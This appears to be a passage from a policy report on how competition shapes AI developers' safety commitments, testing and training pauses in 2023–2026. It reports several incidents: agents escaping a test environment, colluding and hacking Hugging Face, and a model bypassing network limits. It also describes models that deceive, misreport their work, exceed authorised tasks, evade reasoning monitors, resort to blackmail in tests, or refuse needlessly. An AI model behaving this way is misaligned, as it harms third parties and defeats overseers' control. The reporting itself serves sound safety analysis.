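Later versions in 2026 were stricter in some ways and looser in others. In April Anthropic stated explicitly that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. Until July, Anthropic shared the complete reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now guarantees them to at least 200 employees, and everyone else with regular clearance gets a version with minimal cuts.

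### The developers' defence

Anthropic's main defence is that the total danger depends on every developer. It argues that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME one-sided commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that the head of Google DeepMind had expressed similar concerns. Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost.

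Another defence is that the old policy gave Anthropic's staff a reason to decide that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because admitting that it had could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Under the new policy, Anthropic can report a high risk without having to pause. It is supposed to explain in its risk reports why it thinks the benefits of going ahead justify the danger, including for internal models that pose significant extra risk.

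Williams and Freund reacted badly to the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They pointed out that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard. But they worried that other developers would copy the weaker promises without adding the new reports, and noted that Anthropic would still largely be judging itself.

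Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many people who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some no longer trusted any developer's safety promises. The competitor clause had always made the old promise conditional, but Anthropic hadn't corrected people who thought it was unconditional.

This is unusually direct evidence that rivalry can weaken a safety commitment, because the company that weakened it gave competition as the reason. It isn't conclusive, since blaming rivals is more comfortable than admitting that a promise was too demanding. Karnofsky also argued that the highest security standards aren't currently achievable, so even a developer with no rivals might eventually have had to choose between a long pause and a weaker promise, though it could have paused without losing its position to a competitor.

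### What a framework can still do

OpenAI's experience suggests that a safety framework can still matter after its developer adds exceptions. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into systems at Hugging Face, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune that one of those models appeared to meet OpenAI's own criteria for "critical" cyber capability. Outsiders could make that specific accusation only because OpenAI had published the criteria.

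In August, OpenAI announced that a different model, Astra, might have reached the critical level, and that the company had paused some training for two weeks. According to Fortune (2026), the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, and this was its first pause for safety reasons. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both Astra's abilities and the Hugging Face incident as reasons for the pause, so the framework was at most part of the cause. OpenAI also said it would revise the framework.

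Anthropic took the opposite position that month, saying its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. Then in November, within a year of dropping its promise to pause, it voluntarily delayed its next model. A policy's requirements are therefore a poor predictor of what a developer will do, though a firm requirement makes it easier for outsiders to object when the developer carries on with development.

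In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but thinks people underestimate the race to the top. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible. This is a much weaker commitment than Anthropic's old one, under which missing safeguards were reason enough to pause.

### Do scorecards make developers compete on safety?

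Public scorecards could make such weakening costly. The Future of Life Institute designed its AI Safety Index to create "reputational pressure". For the summer 2026 edition, seven independent experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post about an article in IEEE Spectrum, gives some of the grades from the 2024 edition, which covered six companies. The table compares that edition with two later ones:

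| Developer | 2024 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D+ or lower | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | D- | D- |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F |
| DeepSeek | not graded | D | F |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | F |

Grades rose after 2024. They may have risen because companies compete for them, but developers were also publishing frameworks to meet the Seoul deadline and preparing for new laws, and either could also have raised grades. Of the eight companies graded in both of the latest two editions, only one improved and four got worse. Meta's rise from an F to a D+ is the most plausible effect of the index, but Meta was rebuilding its AI group at the time, and safer practices would have raised its grade whatever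 the reason for them.

The index may have done more for disclosure. Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies had taken part in the institute's survey for the first time, giving the public new information. By summer 2026, however, four of the nine companies did not respond. All four (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) received a D- or an F. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the institute's criteria did not suit its approach of letting users download its models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The index therefore seems to put the least pressure on the companies with the lowest grades.

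The grades may also put too little pressure on the leading companies. The institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause. Anthropic nevertheless kept its C+ and its first place after removing its best-known commitment, because the grade combines many practices and its rivals had retreated too. OpenAI fell to a C overall but took first place from Anthropic in one of the six categories, risk assessment, where reviewers credited its broader tests and work with outside evaluators. A company can therefore gain by improving in one area while weakening its promises in another.

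Scorecards that test models directly depend less on what companies disclose. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced one that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests, including when users try common tricks, while still answering harmless ones. Customers can use these scores to choose a product, so developers have a commercial reason to score well. But a developer could rank first without a plan for handling a model too dangerous to release.

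## Testing time and release decisions, 2023 to 2026

If competition makes developers rush, we would expect them to spend less time testing each model before release. OpenAI's record is the best documented. Its testing periods shrank between 2023 and 2025, but in 2026 the company paused training twice and cancelled the release of a model.

### From months of testing to days

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google and Microsoft hurried to respond. On 6 February 2023 Google announced a chatbot called Bard with an advertisement that included a wrong answer about a space telescope. The next day Microsoft gave the first users access to a chatbot in its Bing search engine. The chatbot produced threats against some of them and a declaration of love to a *New York Times* reporter, and within ten days Microsoft had limited conversations to five questions.

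OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months testing and adjusting it before its release in March 2023. Those six months have become the usual standard for careful testing, but they are an imperfect one because much of that time passed before ChatGPT set off the race. Some of the public was also using a version of GPT-4 through Bing's chatbot five weeks before OpenAI released the model.

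In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to test its most powerful models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which relayed the report, quoted a current tester who thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious. Some OpenAI researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons.

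OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, relying on automated tools and on tests of nearly final models. Automation addresses part of the complaint, because a program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, so a week of testing in 2025 could cover work that took people far longer in 2023. But automated tests cover only dangers that someone has already thought of, and experts still need time to invent new tricks or to measure how much a model helps a beginner. Tests of a nearly final model can also miss faults that the last stage of training introduces.

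GPT-4 was a bigger step than most later releases, and a developer that updates its models often can reuse some earlier tests, so the fall in testing time from months to days exaggerates how much testing was lost. Competition probably still explains part of the fall. In August 2026, Shepparton News also said OpenAI had greatly sped up its vetting of new models as competition intensified.

### The pause of August 2026

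On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold.

OpenAI's explanations were not quite consistent. In writing, it cited the July break-in at Hugging Face as well as Astra's abilities. But it told journalists that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

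The accident is the most likely first cause of the slowdown, given the order of events. Immediately after it, OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. By 30 July, Altman had said that the breach forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI did not announce until 7 August that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). That finding came from OpenAI's own tests, and its safety framework then required it to slow Astra's development, so internal review probably prolonged the slowdown.

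Four days before the announcement, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, so OpenAI was not copying Anthropic. Competition for staff may have mattered more. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom argued that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause, Axios reported. OpenAI had recently lost its head of safety systems. But Freedman was judging from outside the company, and OpenAI did not mention departures as a reason.

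The pause delayed Astra only briefly. By 11 September, five weeks after warning about the model's abilities, OpenAI had released it as GPT-6 Astra. Customers used it so heavily that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. SecureBio had four business days with Astra, which suggests that the pause did not bring back long outside tests.

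At the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it, too, had paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the pause followed two incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, so part of the warning came from a watchdog's test. OpenAI's announcement may have encouraged Anthropic to go public, but Anthropic also had its own incidents to respond to. It had begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, three months before those incidents came to light.

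Nolan describes the two companies as competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lose customers. If so, rivalry encourages developers to announce pauses but also limits how long the pauses last.

### A second pause and a cancelled release

On 20 September an OpenAI research model got around the network restrictions on its training and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, staff should have paused the run within 30 minutes unless they could show that the alert was false.

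OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools. The company said in a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* that its safety case, a structured argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead, had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

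An accident that OpenAI's own monitor detected clearly caused this pause. Outsiders would have had little chance of noticing one model sending a few questions to a chatbot. The safety case mattered too, because OpenAI had written down an assumption and could see that the assumption had failed.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). It had planned to launch the model in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less inclined to give up on difficult work, but OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the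 risk of unauthorised actions.

Internal review is the most likely cause of the decision. The accident of 20 September did not involve GPT-6.1 Astra, but it may have made OpenAI's managers more cautious. AISI, a watchdog, also reported that day that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI may have known of those results beforehand, but Jain attributed the decision to the company's own tests.

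Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the cancellation came a day before OpenAI's annual conference for software developers, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. He rejects the suspicion that the cancellation was meant to advertise how powerful OpenAI's models are, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. He gives the company credit but argues that governments should make such decisions, because rivals have strong incentives to exploit a careful developer's delay.

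This decision counts against the view that competition always pushes unsafe models onto the market. But customers would notice these faults. A business does not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work, so OpenAI had both a commercial reason and a safety reason to hold the model back. It might be less willing to cancel a model that served its customers well but endangered other people.

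### What the extra seven weeks produced

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. In OpenAI's published test results, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and honest reporting was one of the areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had failed. In some tests it was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

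OpenAI therefore seems to have accepted a model that behaved about as well as the last one it sold, and in some respects worse. Mowshowitz thinks unchanged scores mean OpenAI is falling behind, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the problems to get harder. OpenAI could answer that it also strengthened the safeguards around the model, so the model's own behaviour isn't the only protection.

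Rivalry gave OpenAI a reason not to wait longer. The release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI also announced that the model had beaten Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work. This does not prove that OpenAI lowered its standard to compete, since seven weeks may have been enough to correct the worst faults.

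### Employees ask for a way to slow down

On 28 July, employees of several developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a one-sentence statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, recorded 1,134 signatures that day, almost a quarter of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 came from employees of Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Two days later the total was 1,293, according to Notebookcheck.

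The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement within hours. So senior people who could slow their own companies were asking the government for help. They reasoned as in a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone would be better off cooperating but each party fears being the only one to cooperate. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can more easily hold back together when each can see what the other is doing, so a way to verify a slowdown could matter more than another promise.

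Nolan reported that some people in the industry saw the summer's training pauses as a direct result of the statement. The dates make this doubtful for OpenAI, which restricted its research runs immediately after the July accident. Altman also spoke of a training pause within two days of the statement's publication. The statement could still have influenced how long OpenAI's pause lasted or how openly the company described it. According to Shepparton News, OpenAI did not answer questions about when the two-week pause began, so outsiders cannot settle the matter.

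### Amodei's essay and the quick agreement

Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two main reasons for his new caution: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that such a group could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months, according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026).

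Amodei did not think a slowdown made much sense when others proposed one in 2023. Models were then too weak to act coherently on their own or to carry out serious deception and cyberattacks, so researchers could learn little about those dangers from them. Sharma (2026) reports in *From AI race to AI brakes* that Amodei now believes an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend the time on alignment and testing. This fits Anthropic's original argument that safety research needs powerful models, but that argument now supports keeping models at their current level for longer.

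Under the essay's three-part plan, Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did, developers would agree on common safety standards, and governments would cooperate. In a passage quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, Amodei defined pacing as taking enough time to make models safe and to let outsiders confirm it. He did not propose to stop training.

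Altman and Musk endorsed the essay within hours, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with its direction the same day but wrote that the details needed work. Altman already held a similar view, so his quick endorsement may not have been imitation. Siddiqui had reported a day earlier that Altman had talked at a recent staff meeting about a voluntary pause joined by rivals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also written that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers shared safety standards, as quoted in Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026).

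The endorsers also gave up little by offering their support. OpenAI was short of computing power at the time, and a company in that position can use some of the chips it saves on training to serve paying customers. Musk was Anthropic's rival but also rented data centre capacity to it, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Neither Musk nor Hassabis announced a pause of his own with his endorsement.

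### Whom a joint slowdown would protect

Critics suspected the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" of wanting rules that would favour their own employers, a problem known as regulatory capture. The AI Daily Brief also reported complaints that the signatories were naive about China and that the companies could stop on their own.

Whether a slowdown protects the leading companies depends on the rule. If it stops everyone from training models more capable than today's best, the leaders have to wait while others catch up. If it requires the same expensive safety evidence from every developer, small companies suffer most. If this evidence cost $100 million a year, for example, that would be 0.2% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $200 million. An agreement among the leaders alone could also let them all spend less on chips without fear of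 losing customers to one another, as in a cartel. American competition law might forbid such an agreement.

The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic are evidence against the most cynical explanation, that the companies want only protection. A company with that motive would have waited for a rule that also bound its rivals. But a company can sincerely fear its own technology and still prefer the rule that hurts it least, so outsiders have good reason to examine any proposal the leading companies make.

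The objection about China has more influence on policy. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued the United States could not pause because China would not. Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind, so his argument is strong against a pause of several years but much weaker against a six-week delay.

### What developers did after calling for a slower pace

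OpenAI changed its procedures as well as pausing. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI admitted that it could not yet make these documents as rigorous as the safety cases used in aviation or nuclear power. By November it required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by staff, and again before public release. It said these requirements slowed its releases. According to The Insider, OpenAI had also built a control system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, which addresses the slow response of 20 September.

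These steps make it harder for a hurried manager to skip a check, but OpenAI still sets the standard and judges whether its own work meets it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable pacing that others could verify, rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down". OpenAI has pledged to develop voluntary standards with other developers, with or without government support, and to press for international agreement on when development should slow or stop.

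Anthropic's November decision to postpone its next training run comes closest to what Amodei's essay proposed, since by his account no incident prompted it. But the postponement was for at least six weeks, and six weeks is about a ninth of the shorter delay he thought could greatly reduce the risk. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total. Each company acted alone, so neither had any assurance that the other, or Google, Meta or xAI, would also slow down rather than use the time to catch up.

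## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to evaluate the safety of each other's models, each using tests it had built for its own. On 27 August, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported Anthropic's results, and OpenAI (2025) published its own.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already on sale. Each company gave the other access through its API, which lets outside software send requests to a model, and relaxed some of the separate filters that normally block dangerous requests. The results therefore describe the models themselves, without the full protection that ordinary customers would have had.

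### What the tests found

Anthropic had a version of Claude play the user and invent difficult situations in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones. Claude Opus 4 then scored the transcripts, usually without being given the name of the model under test.

The clearest problem was misuse. When the instructions encouraged them to comply, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with making drugs and bombs and with planning terrorist attacks, often after a simple direct request. Claude Opus 4 did some of the same things but resisted more. Sonnet 4 and o3 were the most cautious. In a milder case, GPT-4.1 recommended risky investments for a retired widow who needed a steady income, because they would roughly triple her adviser's fees. Bowman and colleagues' scores depended on 250 fairly arbitrary starting prompts, so they gave no reliable overall rate of misuse, and only clear differences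 between models were meaningful.

Every model except o3 had some trouble with flattery. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were especially likely to encourage users who seemed delusional. They usually suggested at first that the person seek help, then became supportive after a few more messages. Needless refusals were rare, at about 4% of conversations for o3 and under 1% for Sonnet 4. In fictional scenarios that gave a model a motive for blackmail, o3 resorted to it in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to modify the scenarios for these two models, so the figures are not comparable with those for Claude.

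OpenAI focused on whether Claude followed its instructions, resisted tricks and told the truth. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 scored perfectly on a test of keeping a password secret. OpenAI also tested "jailbreaks", which are tricks that get a model to answer forbidden questions, by asking 60 such questions in about 20 variations each. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. The trick that worked best on the Claude models was asking how people had done something harmful in the past.

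The models differed most on factual questions. With web search switched off, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in some tests. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers but also made more false statements. In another test, the ratio of correct to incorrect answers was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models. If two models are each right half the time when they answer, one that answers 90 out of 100 questions gives 45 right answers and 45 wrong ones, while one that answers 30 gives 15 of each. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

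OpenAI also looked for deception in 13 simulated tasks that it had designed with Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. In one, a model could falsely report that it had finished an impossible programming job. Overall, the two companies' models hardly differed.

### What a rival notices and what it may distort

A rival's tests can cover situations that a developer hasn't thought to try. Anthropic tested whether models would take drastic action on their own. In one simulation, GPT-4.1 was in charge of a city's water supply and emailed reporters about unfair distribution. OpenAI called such unusual scenarios valuable. OpenAI's tests also showed that models from different companies fail in different ways. When told to tutor a student without revealing the answer, o3 tended to give in to appeals to authority or kindness, while Sonnet 4 tended to accept a claim that the rules had changed. A team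 that tests only its own models could easily concentrate on the tricks that work on those models.

But most of the findings were not new to the company whose models were tested. OpenAI wrote that it had already seen similar results for its reasoning models and that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities. The public gained more, because it got an expert competitor's evidence about products that millions of people used.

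Anthropic concluded that o3 and o4-mini were as well aligned as its own models or better, even though a rival has a commercial reason to exaggerate faults. Unfamiliarity with the other company's models seems to have distorted the results more than hostility did. Anthropic's tests had models use software tools through a text format designed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with this format in about 6% of transcripts. OpenAI's automatic grader wrongly marked some careful refusals as failures, more often for Claude models than for OpenAI's. After checking many answers by hand, OpenAI said that these grading errors explained most of Claude's apparent disadvantage on the main jailbreak test.

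Companies that test each other also have a reason to soften their criticism, since a harsh report could provoke one in return. OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings. This also gave each a chance to ask for gentler wording, though there is no evidence that either did. Neither had to criticise a model the other was about to launch. OpenAI had released GPT-5 earlier in August, and its report repeatedly mentioned that GPT-5 had improved on the older models.

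### What changed afterwards

Both companies reported improvements in their next models, but neither credited them to the exchange. OpenAI said GPT-5 was less prone to flattery, false answers and misuse. It launched GPT-5 about a month after the tests ended, so most of the work behind these improvements was probably already under way. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.1 was significantly better than Opus 4 on misuse and moderately better on flattery. It had also changed its standing instructions to Claude to reduce flattery.

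The effect on the tests themselves is more believable. Bowman and colleagues said the exercise had shown them many ways to improve Anthropic's evaluations, and OpenAI said it had re-examined some of its own. Neither described a specific test it had rewritten as a result. According to iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba concluded from the exercise that OpenAI's models should refuse more often and Anthropic's less.

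The exchange therefore produced some safety research and useful disclosure, but it has not been shown to have changed a model or a release date. It could hardly have delayed a release, because every model tested was already public.

### A second agreement that stalled

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, hoped in 2025 that such tests would become a "regular practice". Both companies said they planned to expand them and hoped other developers would join. But a second round seems to have stopped after it reached the lawyers.

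On 21 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had discussed a legally binding agreement. Each would have had API access to the other's commercial models and would have promised not to keep the other's data. A Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, adds that the talks took place earlier in the year and excluded unreleased models.

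Two accounts of what happened next conflict, though neither describes a completed agreement. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described the negotiations as continuing. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, cited a claim from the podcast The AI Daily Brief that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. The word "neared" in the original headline fits Ehsan's version better, but both accounts are second-hand.

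Anthropic has continued to test rivals' models without an agreement. In summer 2026 it ran simulations on its own models and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI to see whether they would take harmful actions. Anyone with API access can do much of this, so the main benefit of the 2025 agreement was the relaxed filters. An agreement that covered unreleased models would add far more, because a rival could then find a fault in time to delay the launch.

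### Why developers rarely do this

A company that lets a rival test its model reveals the model's strengths and where its safeguards fail. The rival could also use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. The proposed ban on keeping data would have reduced this risk, but the model's owner would have had trouble checking that the tester obeyed it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic fear that even neutral evaluators embedded at a developer could carry secrets to its competitors.

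Terms of use are another obstacle. In August 2025, the month the results came out, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools, alleging that OpenAI's programmers had broken its terms by using Claude while building new GPT models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Contracts can settle such disputes when both sides want a deal. OpenAI planned to stop supplying models to Grok Build, a programming tool owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, because it doubted that SpaceX would respect its terms. In December 2026, OpenAI agreed to continue under stronger rules on the use of its models' output, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. But that was a supply contract, and a safety test doesn't bring in comparable business.

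Joint testing also takes staff time. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run, but Bowman and colleagues said that close coordination took a lot of organising and often required experience with unfamiliar models. They expected such coordination to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing and thought that publishing test materials for anyone to use would reach more developers.

Musk, who has proposed a similar scheme, said a company that released a model after a rival's warning would face "enormous" liability, according to Ehsan. That risk would make a warning hard to ignore, but it also gives company lawyers a reason to avoid receiving one.

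### When cooperation becomes illegal

American antitrust law creates another risk. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some kinds, including agreements to fix prices or restrict output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks joint testing and accident reports would probably survive this scrutiny, but later suggested that fear of regulators may explain why the 2025 exchange covered only public models. Trade secrets explain it at least as well. OpenAI and Anthropic completed that exchange without any special exemption. According to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said in September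 2026 that the company could work with Anthropic and Google on safety without the limited waiver Anthropic had proposed.

The legal danger is much greater for a joint pause. Felstead examines four versions, which the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had proposed for cases in which a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

| How developers come to pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
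|---|---|
| Each decides alone | Low, because there is no agreement |
| They sign a contract to pause together | High, because a court may see a restriction of output |
| Each promises a shared auditor to pause when any developer's model fails | Significant, though independent and objective tests would help the defence |
| A law requires them to pause | None |

A lawsuit may test when public support for a slowdown counts as an unlawful agreement. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. The plaintiffs treat the endorsements of Amodei's essay six days earlier as an unlawful agreement to slow down, which would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They do not object to companies slowing down individually.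 To win, they will need to show that the public statements of support amounted to an agreement, which will be difficult if each company went on to make its own decisions.

### Felstead's proposals

Felstead wants to permit safety cooperation without giving developers a general exemption from antitrust law. One proposal is to extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research. Companies that notify the government of a project can also limit damages to the actual loss, instead of the usual triple. The act already seems to cover much joint testing, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead would add a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review.

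Another proposal, a draft bill from the Law Reform Institute, would let companies share information about the risks of frontier models without breaking antitrust law. It copies a 2015 law that does the same for information about cyberattacks. Under the bill, the government could still ask a court to stop conduct that harmed competition.

Felstead also suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issue new guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The agencies withdrew the old ones in December 2024 and asked for public comments on a replacement in February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). The old guidelines gave special protection to groups of companies with no more than 20% of a market, or to joint research when at least three independent rivals were doing comparable work.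 Felstead doubts that either rule would help the leading AI developers. Guidelines also don't prevent private lawsuits like the one filed in September. Developers could ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance, which is slower but requires no new law.

### The risk of a safety cartel

Critics fear that developers would use such permission to stop competing. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it a pretext for building a cartel. One complaint is that a joint slowdown protects the leading companies, but cooperation can also reduce safety effort directly.

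For example, Clubic recounts that several European carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. AI developers that began by sharing tests could likewise agree on a passing score that none of them would exceed. Each would save money, and customers could no longer reward the most careful one. A joint test can also keep competitors out. aicentral, in *The “Safety” Cartel*, points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when a rival's model can reach the market.

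Developers also seem more willing to cooperate when it protects their own products. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect distillation, although they were unsure how much the law allowed. Since legal doubt did not stop them from sharing this information, it is a weak excuse for failing to repeat the safety tests.

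The 2025 exchange had little in common with a cartel. Neither company promised to sell less, move more slowly or limit its safeguards, and both published their findings, which let customers compare their products. An antitrust exemption could require the same publication and let smaller developers take part on equal terms. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that developers would be safer legally if they emphasised joint safety procedures and treated any delay as a consequence, because antitrust economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output. But a joint promise to wait for the results could still slow every participant, so the agreement's wording alone would not show whether it helped the public.

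## The Hugging Face incident and the outside investigation of OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several AI models, including one it did not plan to release. Hundreds of agents running on these models escaped their test environment, worked together without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did, even though OpenAI ran the test and held the records.

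### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August, a long technical report and a summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Together they give this order of events:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent communicating and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to one of the hacking tests, but the staff on call advise that it need not stop |
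| 5 July | Another alert reveals that agents have taken control of an internal system, which OpenAI then repairs |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the hacking tests |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI starts a new investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
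| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

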